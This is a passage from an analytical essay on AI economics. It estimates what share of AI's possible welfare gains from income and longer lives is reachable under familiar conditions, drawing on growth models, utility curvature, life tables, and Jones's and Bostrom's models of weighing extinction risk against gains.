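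Jones and Tonetti also include feedback from automation to ideas, but their results depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. So bottlenecks can delay explosive growth for decades without preventing it. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't change their result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

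Evidence from AI companies in late 2026 is mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to automate. METR used internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. In November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

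In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. We would expect this if writing code were no longer the slowest step. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless things changed quickly or the company measures "speed-up" narrowly.

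AI research is also an unusually favourable case because its experiments run on computers and need no patients. Even a confirmed doubling of its speed wouldn't show that medicine could move twice as fast.

### Whether most of the value comes from research at all

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that people overrate research as a source of AI's economic value. They attribute only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988 to spending on research and development, and about half to workers having more equipment. They also argue that an AI able to do everything a researcher does, including running experiments and coordinating with colleagues, could do most other jobs too. Broad automation would then arrive at about the same time as automated research and be worth much more.

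Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible result in their review of growth models. Automating production alone would greatly raise growth in all the main cases. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it by itself.

The 20% figure may understate research's contribution to growth. Firms keep buying more equipment per worker partly because new ideas make the equipment worth buying. In the standard growth theory that Jones and Summers use, income per person would eventually stop growing without new ideas, however much firms invested. Even when they count equipment's contribution separately, they attribute two thirds of growth to innovation. But some of that innovation may come from better management or practice on the job, so the true share for formal research probably lies between 20% and two thirds.

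Another objection comes from a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, in which full automation of software research and very modest automation elsewhere are enough to transform the economy. AI might therefore not need to do a researcher's whole job to have that effect. Past data would also be a poor guide, since no earlier technology could multiply the number of researchers. The objection depends on how strong the software loop is, which evidence from AI companies doesn't yet settle. Medical research also has benefits that productivity statistics miss, so Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger for income than for health.

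This disagreement matters a lot for the familiar share, because broad automation is much more likely than faster research to need new ways of providing incomes. Suppose 70% of the gain from research fits familiar conditions, as in the drug example, but only 10% of the gain from broad automation does. The familiar share is then 22% if research supplies 20% of the total gain, and 46% if it supplies 60%. Explosive growth would lower the 46% figure, since research would then raise incomes far beyond anything people have lived with.

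## Converting income growth into welfare

The familiar shares of income calculated so far, such as the toy country's 25%, count every extra dollar equally. The familiar share of welfare is higher because people tend to spend their first extra dollars on what they want most. Someone whose income rises from $50,000 to $100,000 might pay off debts, move somewhere quieter and stop worrying about dental bills. They would spend the next $150,000, which only the unrestricted world provides, on things that matter less to them.

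### From a share of income to a share of welfare

Economists usually represent this with a utility function that has a single parameter, the curvature gamma (γ):

utility = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln c if γ = 1

Here c is yearly consumption. The examples below use income instead, which makes no difference if people spend the same fraction of their income in every world. An extra dollar is worth c^(−γ), so when a person's consumption doubles, the value of the next dollar falls to a half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. If γ is 0, utility is linear and every dollar is worth the same.

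Suppose AI multiplies income by k in the familiar world and by K in the unrestricted one, and set income without further AI to 1. The familiar gain in utility is then (k^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ). The unrestricted gain is the same expression with K in place of k. Dividing the first by the second cancels the 1 − γ:

familiar share = (k^(1 − γ) − 1) / (K^(1 − γ) − 1)

The table applies this to the toy country and to the much larger, 55-fold rise in income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). The average person in the world would need slightly less than a fourfold rise to reach the American level.

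| Gamma | Familiar share | Fourfold rise out of 55-fold | Toy country (twofold out of fivefold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | (k − 1) / (K − 1) | 6% | 25% |
| 1 | ln k / ln K | 35% | 43% |
| 2 | (1 − 1/k) / (1 − 1/K) | 76% | 63% |
| 3 | (1 − 1/k²) / (1 − 1/K²) | 94% | 78% |

If gamma is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so the familiar share can't fall below 1 − k^(1 − γ), however optimistic the forecast for the unrestricted world. At a gamma of 2, for example, a fourfold rise in income provides at least 75% of the gain. At a gamma of 1 there is no ceiling, and the share keeps falling as K grows. For the same fourfold rise, raising K from 55 to 1,000 lowers the share from 35% to 20%.

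The opportunity cost shrinks too. If we value the toy country's yearly loss of $150,000 per person by what an extra dollar is worth to someone earning $50,000, it comes to about $46,000 at a gamma of 1 (ln 2.5 × $50,000) and $15,000 at a gamma of 2 ((1/2 − 1/5) × $50,000).

### Jones's model of consumption and risk

Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In the simple version of the model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The society chooses the number of years in advance, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume a constant amount forever.

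The calculation needs a value for being alive, so Jones adds a constant to the utility function and sets the utility of death to zero. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million and a typical 40-year-old has 40 years left, a year of life is worth about $250,000. Americans consume about $40,000 each, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as

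risk of extinction × value of a year of life < growth in consumption

where the value of a year of life is in years of consumption. With a 1% risk and 10% growth, the society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. That value starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar does less for them. How fast it rises depends on gamma.

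If c is consumption relative to today's, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c when gamma is 1. That value reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means consumption has risen about 55-fold. When gamma is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of only 57%.

| Gamma | Best rise in consumption | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
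| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

The number 7 comes from the constant Jones adds. At a gamma of 2, yearly utility is the constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. The constant has to be 7 for a year of life to be worth six years of consumption today. Utility is therefore 7 − 1 = 6 now and approaches 7 as consumption becomes infinite. On these assumptions, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than an average American year now, and doubling consumption would achieve half of that improvement.

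In a second version, growth takes time and consumption rises by 2% a year even without AI. At a gamma of 2, the society should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. Both limits are far higher if AI also lowers mortality, because the ceiling on utility from consumption doesn't apply to extra years of life.

The results also depend on the assumed risk, and Jones calls his values for it "completely made up". If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the society should stop when a year of life is worth five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six to the average American, so the society should never run the AI.

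Poorer people would reasonably choose differently. At a gamma of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. Even at the 2% risk, that person would want to run the AI until their consumption had risen by 71%.

The constant matters when we compare income with survival. It drops out of the familiar share of income because it adds the same amount to all three worlds' totals, and the formula uses only the differences between them. So an analyst can estimate how much of the income gain is familiar without putting a value on life.

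### Evidence on curvature

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, run their model with gammas of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, a range they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. They prefer values above 1, where most of the estimates they cite fall. As a share of the welfare gain from a 55-fold rise in income, the gain from a fourfold rise varies from 22% at a gamma of 0.7 to 76% at a gamma of 2.

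Surveys of well-being are one way to narrow the range of values for gamma. If people's reported well-being rises by the same amount every time income doubles, and their answers measure utility, then gamma is 1.

*Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) found roughly this pattern in polls from 155 countries. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. Countries with twice the GDP per person scored about 0.23 standard deviations higher. The slope was 0.25 for countries below about $15,000 per person and 0.67 for those above, the opposite of what some economists' claim that income stops mattering past that level would imply.

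They made the same comparison between richer and poorer households within each of 98 countries, and the slope was steeper among the richer households in 61. In an American poll of 1,014 people, 35% of those with household incomes under $10,000 called themselves very happy, compared with 60% at $75,000 to $150,000 and 83% at $250,000 to $500,000. Everyone above $500,000 called themselves very happy, but there were only eight people in that group.

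A steeper slope among rich countries means a gamma below 1 if each step on the scale is an equal gain in well-being, an assumption Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge. Rich countries also tend to have better health care and less corruption, so not all of the difference comes from income.

*The Marginal Utility of Income* estimates gamma directly from six happiness surveys, two of which followed the same people over time. The surveys cover more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and the estimates range only from 1.19 to 1.34. At those values, a fourfold rise in income provides 43% to 51% of the welfare gain from a 55-fold rise.

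How people feel from day to day may differ from how they rate their lives. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional well-being stopped rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, used over a million reports that Americans gave during their days and found that well-being rose with the logarithm of income as steeply above $80,000 as below.

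Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the newer data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023) concludes that the flattening is real but affects only the least happy 20% of people. The 2010 study had found it in the average because its questions couldn't distinguish between high levels of happiness. For the least happy group, happiness rises with income up to $100,000 and then stops rising, according to Knowledge at Wharton. For people in the middle of the happiness range, it rises steadily with the logarithm of income, and for the happiest people it rises faster above $100,000.

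This affects the toy country, where familiar income happens to stop at $100,000. If the least happy fifth gain nothing beyond that point and everyone else has a gamma of 1, the familiar share rises from 43% to 49%. This calculation ignores the difference between household and personal income.

*Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions* (Rohrer and Wenz, 2024) objects that these data don't show how a larger income would affect anyone's happiness. The surveys compare different people, and those who earn more may be happier for reasons other than income. The people who are least happy at one income also might not be the least happy at another.

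If people partly enjoy earning more than their neighbours, comparing neighbours will overstate what they would gain if AI made everyone richer at once. Comparisons between countries are less prone to this error because they compare whole societies.

None of these surveys covers incomes as high as those in the boldest AI forecasts. A 55-fold rise would give the average American about $4.7 million a year. The logarithmic pattern does hold across countries whose incomes differ by more than 55-fold, but that range starts in extreme poverty. A scale that ends at 10 also can't record unlimited gains.

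Hammitt (2026) argues that well-being can't be compared objectively between people, so every estimate of how the value of income changes rests on strong assumptions, and analysts have to use judgment. Reporting results for gammas of both 1 and 2 seems reasonable. The surveys support the lower part of that range, where the familiar share is smaller.

### Goods that don't exist yet

People's choices can only reveal how much they value goods that already exist, and much of the income in a transformed economy might buy things nobody has thought of. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell illustrates the problem with a medieval society whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists would notice that each extra horse adds less to welfare than the one before and might conclude that utility has a ceiling. They would be right about horses, but economic growth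 also brings new products, and Trammell thinks a middle-class American is better off than a middle-class member of that society would be with any number of horses.

In Trammell's model, people divide their spending C equally among L kinds of goods, none of which can make up for the lack of another. At a gamma of 2,

utility = L × (1 − L/C)

More spending raises utility towards a ceiling of L, and new kinds of goods raise that ceiling. If L is 1 and spending, C, is 2, utility is 0.5. Unlimited spending on the same goods would raise it to 1, as would doubling both spending and the range of goods. A bigger loaf of bread doesn't count as a new kind of good, because people could already buy two loaves.

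Trammell thinks this could help explain a puzzle in the evidence on gamma. People accept much lower returns on bonds to avoid the risk of shares, as if gamma were high. But they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, as if gamma were low. Saving for that future makes more sense if there will be more kinds of things to buy.

For example, suppose the interest rate is 4%, people discount the future by 1% a year out of impatience, and consumption grows by 2% a year. The usual formula gives a gamma of (4 − 1) / 2, or 1.5. If the range of goods grows by 1% a year, consumption of each good grows by only 1%, and the same behaviour implies a gamma of 3. The gamma of 3 applies to having more of the same goods, and the gamma of 1.5 applies to growth that also brings new goods. Habits and competition with neighbours could also explain the puzzle, so the puzzle is only weak evidence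 for the model.

Historical evidence suggests that new goods matter for welfare, but it doesn't establish how much. *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* (Greenwood and Uysal, 2005) models the rise of non-farm products in the United States between 1800 and 2000, and estimates that welfare grew by at least 1.5% a year and perhaps by as much as 10%. Over two centuries, growth of 1.5% a year multiplies welfare by about 20, while growth of 10% multiplies it by about 190 million.

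A growth forecast isn't enough to determine welfare either, because GDP growth can slow when people invent something good. Growth in real consumption is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines an economy where the food supply grows by 5% a year and people then invent string quartets, whose supply grows by 1%. Once half of all spending goes to quartets, growth is only 3%, even though people have just as much food as they would have had without quartets, plus the music. People's lives could therefore be very different under two forecasts with the same K.

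The best reply to the objection is that the familiar world would have new goods too. Contact lenses and recorded music were once new, and people bought them in ordinary shops with ordinary wages. Outcome-conservative AI could invent many such things. New goods therefore lower the familiar share only to the extent that they need new arrangements or people lack settled judgments about them.

We can test this in the toy country with a gamma of 2, where the familiar gain is 0.5 units of utility and the unrestricted gain is 0.8, so the share is 63%. Suppose new kinds of goods add another 0.5 units to the unrestricted gain. The share is then 38% if none of that value is available in the familiar world, 58% if half of it is, and 77% if all of it is.

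So the objection undermines the claim that a fourfold rise must provide 75% of any possible gain, but it doesn't show that the true share is low. Some of the most valuable new goods are likely to be medical treatments, and the analyst should count the years of life they add under health.

### Who receives the income

Curvature also means that the same amount of income does more good when it goes to poorer people. An extra dollar is worth 10 times as much to someone living on $10,000 as to someone living on $100,000 if gamma is 1, and 100 times as much if gamma is 2. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts the two dollars equally. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) describes this as a bias against people with lower incomes and recommends giving more weight to their gains.

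In the calculations above, everyone in the toy country had the same income. Suppose instead that, without further AI, half the people earn $20,000 and half earn $80,000, so the average is still $50,000. The table gives the average gain in utility when AI raises average income to $100,000 (familiar) or $250,000 (unrestricted). One unit is 50,000 times the utility of an extra dollar to someone earning $50,000.

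| How people share the extra income | Familiar, γ = 1 | Unrestricted, γ = 1 | Familiar, γ = 2 | Unrestricted, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same amount | 0.87 | 1.83 | 1.01 | 1.36 |
| All incomes rise by the same percentage | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| The richer half gets everything | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

At a gamma of 1, sharing the familiar gain equally does almost as much good as giving the whole unrestricted gain to the richer half, although the unrestricted gain is four times as large. At a gamma of 2, sharing the familiar gain equally does nearly four times as much good as giving the unrestricted gain to the richer half. An analyst who applied the utility function to average income would miss this, so it is important to convert each group's income into utility before averaging.

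Both approaches add up or average people's utility. Growiec and Prettner also describe a rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that counts only the worst-off person. Under that rule, every entry in the table's bottom row would be zero.

An estimate of the familiar share should assume that people share the gains equally well in both worlds, unless there is a specific reason to expect a difference. One possible reason is that existing taxes and benefits could spread a doubling of income fairly widely, but sharing a fivefold rise might take a new arrangement if most of it went to the owners of capital. The unrestricted total includes that arrangement, but people in an actual unrestricted world might not adopt it, and most of them could then be better off in the familiar one.

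## Valuing longer and healthier lives

Extra healthy years keep more of their value than extra income does, so longer lives could make up much of what people would gain from unrestricted AI. The share of that gain reachable within familiar conditions depends mainly on whether ending ageing counts as familiar and on how much weight an analyst gives to years in the distant future. The share is 100% if ending ageing counts. Otherwise, defensible ways of weighting the years give shares from 1.5% to more than half.

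### How economists price better health

Economists often estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay that workers want for more dangerous jobs. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) sets it at $6.3 million, the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency was using at the time.

They then work out what each year of life would have to be worth to produce that total. In their example, a 50-year-old man has 4,000 hours a year to divide between work and free time, worth $120,000 at his wage of $30 an hour. Under Murphy and Topel's assumptions, he also gets about $253,000 more out of living than his goods and free time cost him. The year is therefore worth $373,000, more than six times the $60,000 he earns. The value of a year falls by more than half between ages 50 and 80 as health declines.

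To value a medical advance, Murphy and Topel multiply the value of each future year by the increase in a person's chance of being alive then. They discount the results and add them up over current and future Americans. A 1% cut in cancer deaths is worth nearly $500 billion, and a cure about $50 trillion, in 2004 dollars. These figures leave out the relief from illness and don't deduct the cost of treatment, which can be large. Between 1970 and 2000, the growth in medical spending offset 36% of the value of the years Americans gained.

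*The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) values longer lives using the figures that the US government applies when it assesses regulations. Ending cancer deaths from 2030 would save 380 million years of life over 35 years. ITIF (2026) gives the total value as about $186 trillion, or roughly $490,000 for each year of life. If cancer deaths instead fell by 80% over 20 years, the benefit would be about $134 trillion. Inflation explains part of the difference between these figures and Murphy and Topel's.

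Dollar values are risky for comparing the familiar and unrestricted worlds, because richer people pay more for the same year of life. In Murphy and Topel's model, a 1% rise in income raises the value of a year of life by more than 1.33%, so people five times as rich would pay over eight times as much. Much of that increase comes from each dollar mattering less to them. Pricing added years at each world's own income therefore exaggerates the unrestricted gain. It is safer to compare years of life first and convert them to welfare afterwards.

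### Why curing one disease adds few years

A life table shows how long people would live on average if the death rate at each age never changed. To estimate the effect of curing a disease, statisticians remove the deaths it causes, keep the death rates from other causes the same, and recalculate the average.

The National Center for Health Statistics' *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* puts a newborn's chance of eventually dying of cancer at 22%. Demo Memo's *What If We Eliminated Cancer?* (2013) reported that eliminating cancer would add 3.2 years to life expectancy at birth. That is an average across everyone, including the 22% who would each gain 14.6 years and the rest who would gain nothing.

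Those patients gain only 14.6 years because most are already old, and other diseases soon become likely to kill them. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) uses a mortality curve for Americans in which the risk of death doubles about every seven years of age. Halving every death rate would give an 82-year-old the risk that a 75-year-old has now, and so add only about seven years of life.

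We can use the same curve to estimate the effect of any cure:

years added ≈ ln(1 / (1 − s)) / 0.0966

Here s is the share of deaths the cure prevents, assumed to be the same at every age, and 0.0966 is the rate at which the risk of death grows with each year of age.

| Disease cured | Share of deaths | Years added |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 22% | 2.6 |
| Heart disease | 31% | 3.8 |
| Both | 53% | 7.8 |

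The figure for heart disease matches the almost 4 years in the official life tables. The figure for cancer is a little lower than the official 3.2 years, probably because cancer causes a larger share of deaths in middle age than in extreme old age. *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging* cites a projection of only 2.2 years. Even that could be too high if people who get cancer tend to be less healthy in other ways. For example, a smoker saved from lung cancer may still have damaged arteries.

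Curing both diseases adds 7.8 years, which is more than the 6.4-year sum of the separate gains. Someone saved from a heart attack benefits more from a cancer cure because they are more likely to live long enough to need it. Murphy and Topel estimate that, for this reason, the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further medical progress by 18%. This is another reason to count the familiar benefits as a group.

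Even with both cures, American life expectancy would rise only from 79 to about 87, two years above Japan's. So the cures on Amodei's list could save an enormous number of lives without extending lifespans far beyond familiar ones.

### What slower ageing would be worth

Treatments that slow ageing would reduce the risk of many diseases at once. Scott and colleagues compare three improvements: living longer with health declining as it does now, staying healthier without living longer, and ageing more slowly, which adds both health and years. The table shows what each is worth to a 40-year-old, using a value of a statistical life of $11.5 million.

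| Added year | Longer life, same decline in health | Healthier life, same length | Slower ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $199,000 | $430,000 | $334,000 |
| Tenth | $149,000 | $332,000 | $286,000 |
| Twentieth | $106,000 | – | $236,000 |
| Thirtieth | $74,000 | – | $190,000 |

The second column shows the value of a year of *healthy life expectancy*, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. An extra healthy year is worth more than twice as much as an extra year of life with the usual decline. Later years are worth less partly because they are further in the future. With slower ageing, the value of later years falls more gradually, because good health makes a long life more attractive and a long life gives people more time to enjoy good health.

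Slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy is worth $37.6 trillion to the United States as a whole, and adding ten years is worth $366.8 trillion. At 2% interest, the value of ten extra years is equivalent to $7.2 trillion a year, or a third of American GDP in 2019.

These totals are uncertain. Other researchers had earlier valued a 2.2-year gain for people over 51 at $7.1 trillion. Scott and colleagues get $21 trillion for a similar gain after adjusting for differences in age group, discount rate and the value of life. They attribute the remaining gap to the earlier researchers' assumption that ageing would slow gradually.

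### Healthier years, extra decades and extra centuries

Americans live 78.9 years on average, but their healthy life expectancy is 68.5 years. Perfect health until death would therefore add 10.4 healthy years without anyone living longer. Few people doubt that this gain would be good, and it would need no new institutions, so it fits within familiar conditions.

One or two extra decades of life are harder to classify as familiar or unfamiliar. If people keep today's ratio of working years to retirement, living to 90 instead of 80 means retiring at about 72 or 73, slightly later than Denmark's planned retirement age of 70. Living to 100 means retiring at 80. No country requires people to work that long, but many people have lived to 100 and some have worked until 80, so twenty extra years is a reasonable upper limit for familiar conditions.

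People disagree about whether ending ageing would be unfamiliar in a way that matters. Lives of several centuries would need new arrangements, but each year could resemble years people already live, and almost everyone would rather be healthy than frail. A healthy person offered one more year at 90, 150 or 300 might readily accept each time.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the opposing view that extra years add little to a life after about seventy. He suspects that people find this plausible because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which rejuvenation could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value living, but the patients weren't choosing between living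 for decades and living for centuries.

Conditions also count as familiar only if people have settled judgments about the world as a whole, and people have none about a society where hardly anyone dies. It therefore seems better to treat ending ageing as unfamiliar in the main estimate. But an analyst should also report the result with ending ageing treated as familiar, because no other classification changes the estimate of added life so much.

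### Bostrom's model of launching superintelligence

Bostrom uses *superintelligence* loosely to mean AI far more capable than people. His model compares launching it immediately with never launching it. He takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the decision.

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, so average remaining life is 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

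With a probability x of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom also considers a successful launch that adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop. The limit is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the limits rise to 99% and 67%.

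The alternative in this model is a world without superintelligence. If the alternative were instead outcome-conservative AI, which could itself lengthen lives, people would have more to lose by choosing a risky unrestricted AI, so the break-even risk would be lower.

Discounting also lowers these limits a lot. If people die at a constant yearly rate m and we discount each future year at a rate ρ, a life is worth

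1 / (m + ρ)

in discounted years. At a 3% discount rate, this gives 18.2 years for a life expectancy of 40, 21.4 for 60 and 32.6 for 1,400. Applying the same test to these values reduces the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, and from 33% to 15%. Most of the 1,400 years come so late that they hardly count.

Bostrom also allows for each additional year of life mattering less. He uses the kind of curved utility function economists use for income, with a gamma of 0.26 based on studies of how people choose between lengths of life. At that gamma, doubling the number of years reduces the value of the next year by only about 16%. For income at a gamma of 1, doubling the amount halves the value of the next dollar.

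### How long to wait

The rest of Bostrom's paper is mostly about when to launch, since safety research could make a later launch less dangerous. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. Waiting for the first year cuts the risk by 2.5 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year and lose a 50% chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance by about 1.25 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to about 32%, the gain from another year's safety progress roughly equals the loss from another year's deaths, so that is the best time to launch.

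We can apply Bostrom's formulas to this case and add his other assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption added | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 3% discount rate | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life twice as good after launch | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Additional years matter less (gamma of 0.26) | About 9 years | About 32% |

Discounting favours a longer wait here because it reduces the present value of a very long life. If life after launch is much better than life now, discounting can instead favour a shorter wait, because waiting postpones the improvement.

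Making the future even better has a limited effect on the best delay. Once life after launch is far more valuable than life before it, the best delay depends on people's chance of reaching that life, and more safety research can still improve that chance.

Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test that system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

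### The familiar share of added life

Bostrom's case of 60 remaining years works well as the familiar world, since it adds two decades and leaves ageing in place. If all years count equally, the familiar share is

(60 − 40) / (1,400 − 40) = 1.5%

At a 3% discount rate, the same calculation with discounted years gives

(21.4 − 18.2) / (32.6 − 18.2) = 23%

(The 23% comes from the unrounded values.) If the familiar world adds only one decade, the shares are 0.7% and 13%.

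The table shows how other assumptions change the result when the familiar world adds two decades.

| How the analyst counts years | Familiar share if ending ageing is unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| All years equally | 1.5% |
| Additional years matter less (gamma of 0.26) | 2.7% |
| 1.5% discount rate | 17% |
| 3% discount rate | 23% |
| 5% discount rate | 26% |
| 3%, with full health in both AI worlds | 34% |
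| 3%, with fixed lifespans | 45% |
| 3%, with fixed lifespans and full health in both AI worlds | 58% |

If ending ageing counts as familiar, every entry becomes 100%.

In the rows with full health, a year without further AI counts as 0.87 of a healthy year, the ratio of American healthy life expectancy to total life expectancy. Adding health raises the share because outcome-conservative AI could provide all of the improvement to full health.

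The rows with fixed lifespans do not use a constant death rate. Under a constant rate, many people would die within a few years without AI, so ending ageing brings large benefits early. In reality, most deaths come late in life. If everyone had exactly 40 years left without AI, 60 with the treatment and 1,400 with ageing ended, they would live through the two extra decades before reaching any of the extra centuries. The familiar share would then be 1 − e^(−0.03 × 20), or 45%. It would also be about 45% for someone with only five years left if the treatment added 20. For a treatment that gives everyone two more decades, 45% is probably more realistic than 23%.

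In Scott and colleagues' estimates for slower ageing, earlier added years are also worth more. For a 40-year-old, the first ten added years provide about 40% of the value of thirty. But their table stops at the thirtieth added year, so we can't use it to estimate the value of centuries.

If years in the unrestricted world were also twice as good, as in one of Bostrom's examples, the 23% would fall to 7%. But some of that improvement would presumably come from higher incomes, so an analyst who has already counted those would be counting them twice.

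Outcome-conservative AI might be able to end ageing if the restriction allowed it. Bostrom notes that effective anti-ageing treatments could come from specialized AI without a full launch of superintelligence, though clinical trials would delay them. People could then wait much longer for a safe launch, because fewer of them would die in the meantime.

### Why longer lives can justify large risks

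Jones finds that with a gamma of 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. The result changes a great deal if AI also lowers the death rate. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that his model society should accept for growth of 10% a year.

| Gamma | Death rate stays at 1% a year | Death rate falls to 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
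| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change people's chances of being alive.

We can reproduce most of this effect without knowing gamma. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year in addition to the death rate, so a constant stream of good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years, at the old death rate and 1/0.015, or about 67 years, at the new one. The society can therefore risk up to 1 − 50/67, or 25%, for the lower death rate alone. Faster growth adds 4 percentage points when gamma is 2.

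The acceptable risk is much smaller for a familiar gain. If life expectancy rose from 100 to 120 years rather than to 200, the same calculation would give about 8%. With a much lower discount rate and infinite consumption, Jones finds that the acceptable risk rises above 90% if the death rate halves, but is about 3% at a gamma of 2 if the death rate stays the same.

### Objections to trading risk for years

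Critics of Bostrom's paper mostly accept its arithmetic but object to what the paper counts. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that the paper leaves out future generations and treats people's well-being as all they want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

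Bostrom writes that his paper's analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In an online discussion, he added that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view. Häggström anticipated this kind of defence and rejected it because he thinks researchers are responsible for which calculations they choose to publish first.

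Another reader started from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then score the same as Bostrom's gamble, yet almost everyone would find it horrifying. The reader argued that the gamble is worse still for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3% could at least rebuild.

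Bostrom replied that the 97% is only the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and that his later models include other considerations. He also saw a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to progress, and pointed out that the lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lifespans. The reader answered that the later models still support launching at high risk, such as the 32% in the example above.

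Bostrom's reply successfully defends the calculation, but it means nobody should use 97% as an acceptable level of risk without further argument. Jones's model has the same limitation. It treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many people see these very differently.

Another objection is that people want their children to have happy lives and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but argued that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people who would benefit from an early launch care about their grandchildren, while young people who could wait care about their parents. This argument doesn't address the wish to live in an understandable world.

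This wish raises the familiar share because it lowers the value of the unrestricted world much more than that of the familiar one. Suppose people would value a year in a world they no longer understood at 0.8 of a year in the familiar world. With Bostrom's constant death rates and a 3% discount rate, the familiar share of added life would rise from 23% to 41%.

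## Counting people who do not yet exist

The familiar shares of income and added life compare what each person would have, but leave out how many people there would be. AI might help people settle other stars, where far more people could live than Earth can hold. If an analyst counts those lives, the familiar share can fall almost to zero, even if familiar conditions would give people alive today most of what they could gain.

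### Who counts

According to *The Nonidentity Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the intuition behind the person-affecting view is that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, however happy the child would have been. An *impersonal view* also counts lives that exist only if someone creates the conditions for them, so an extra happy life makes the world better.

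In practice, the person-affecting view covers few people beyond those alive today. Restricting AI would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations hardly anyone born in the familiar world would also have been born in the unrestricted one.

### Lives lost to delay

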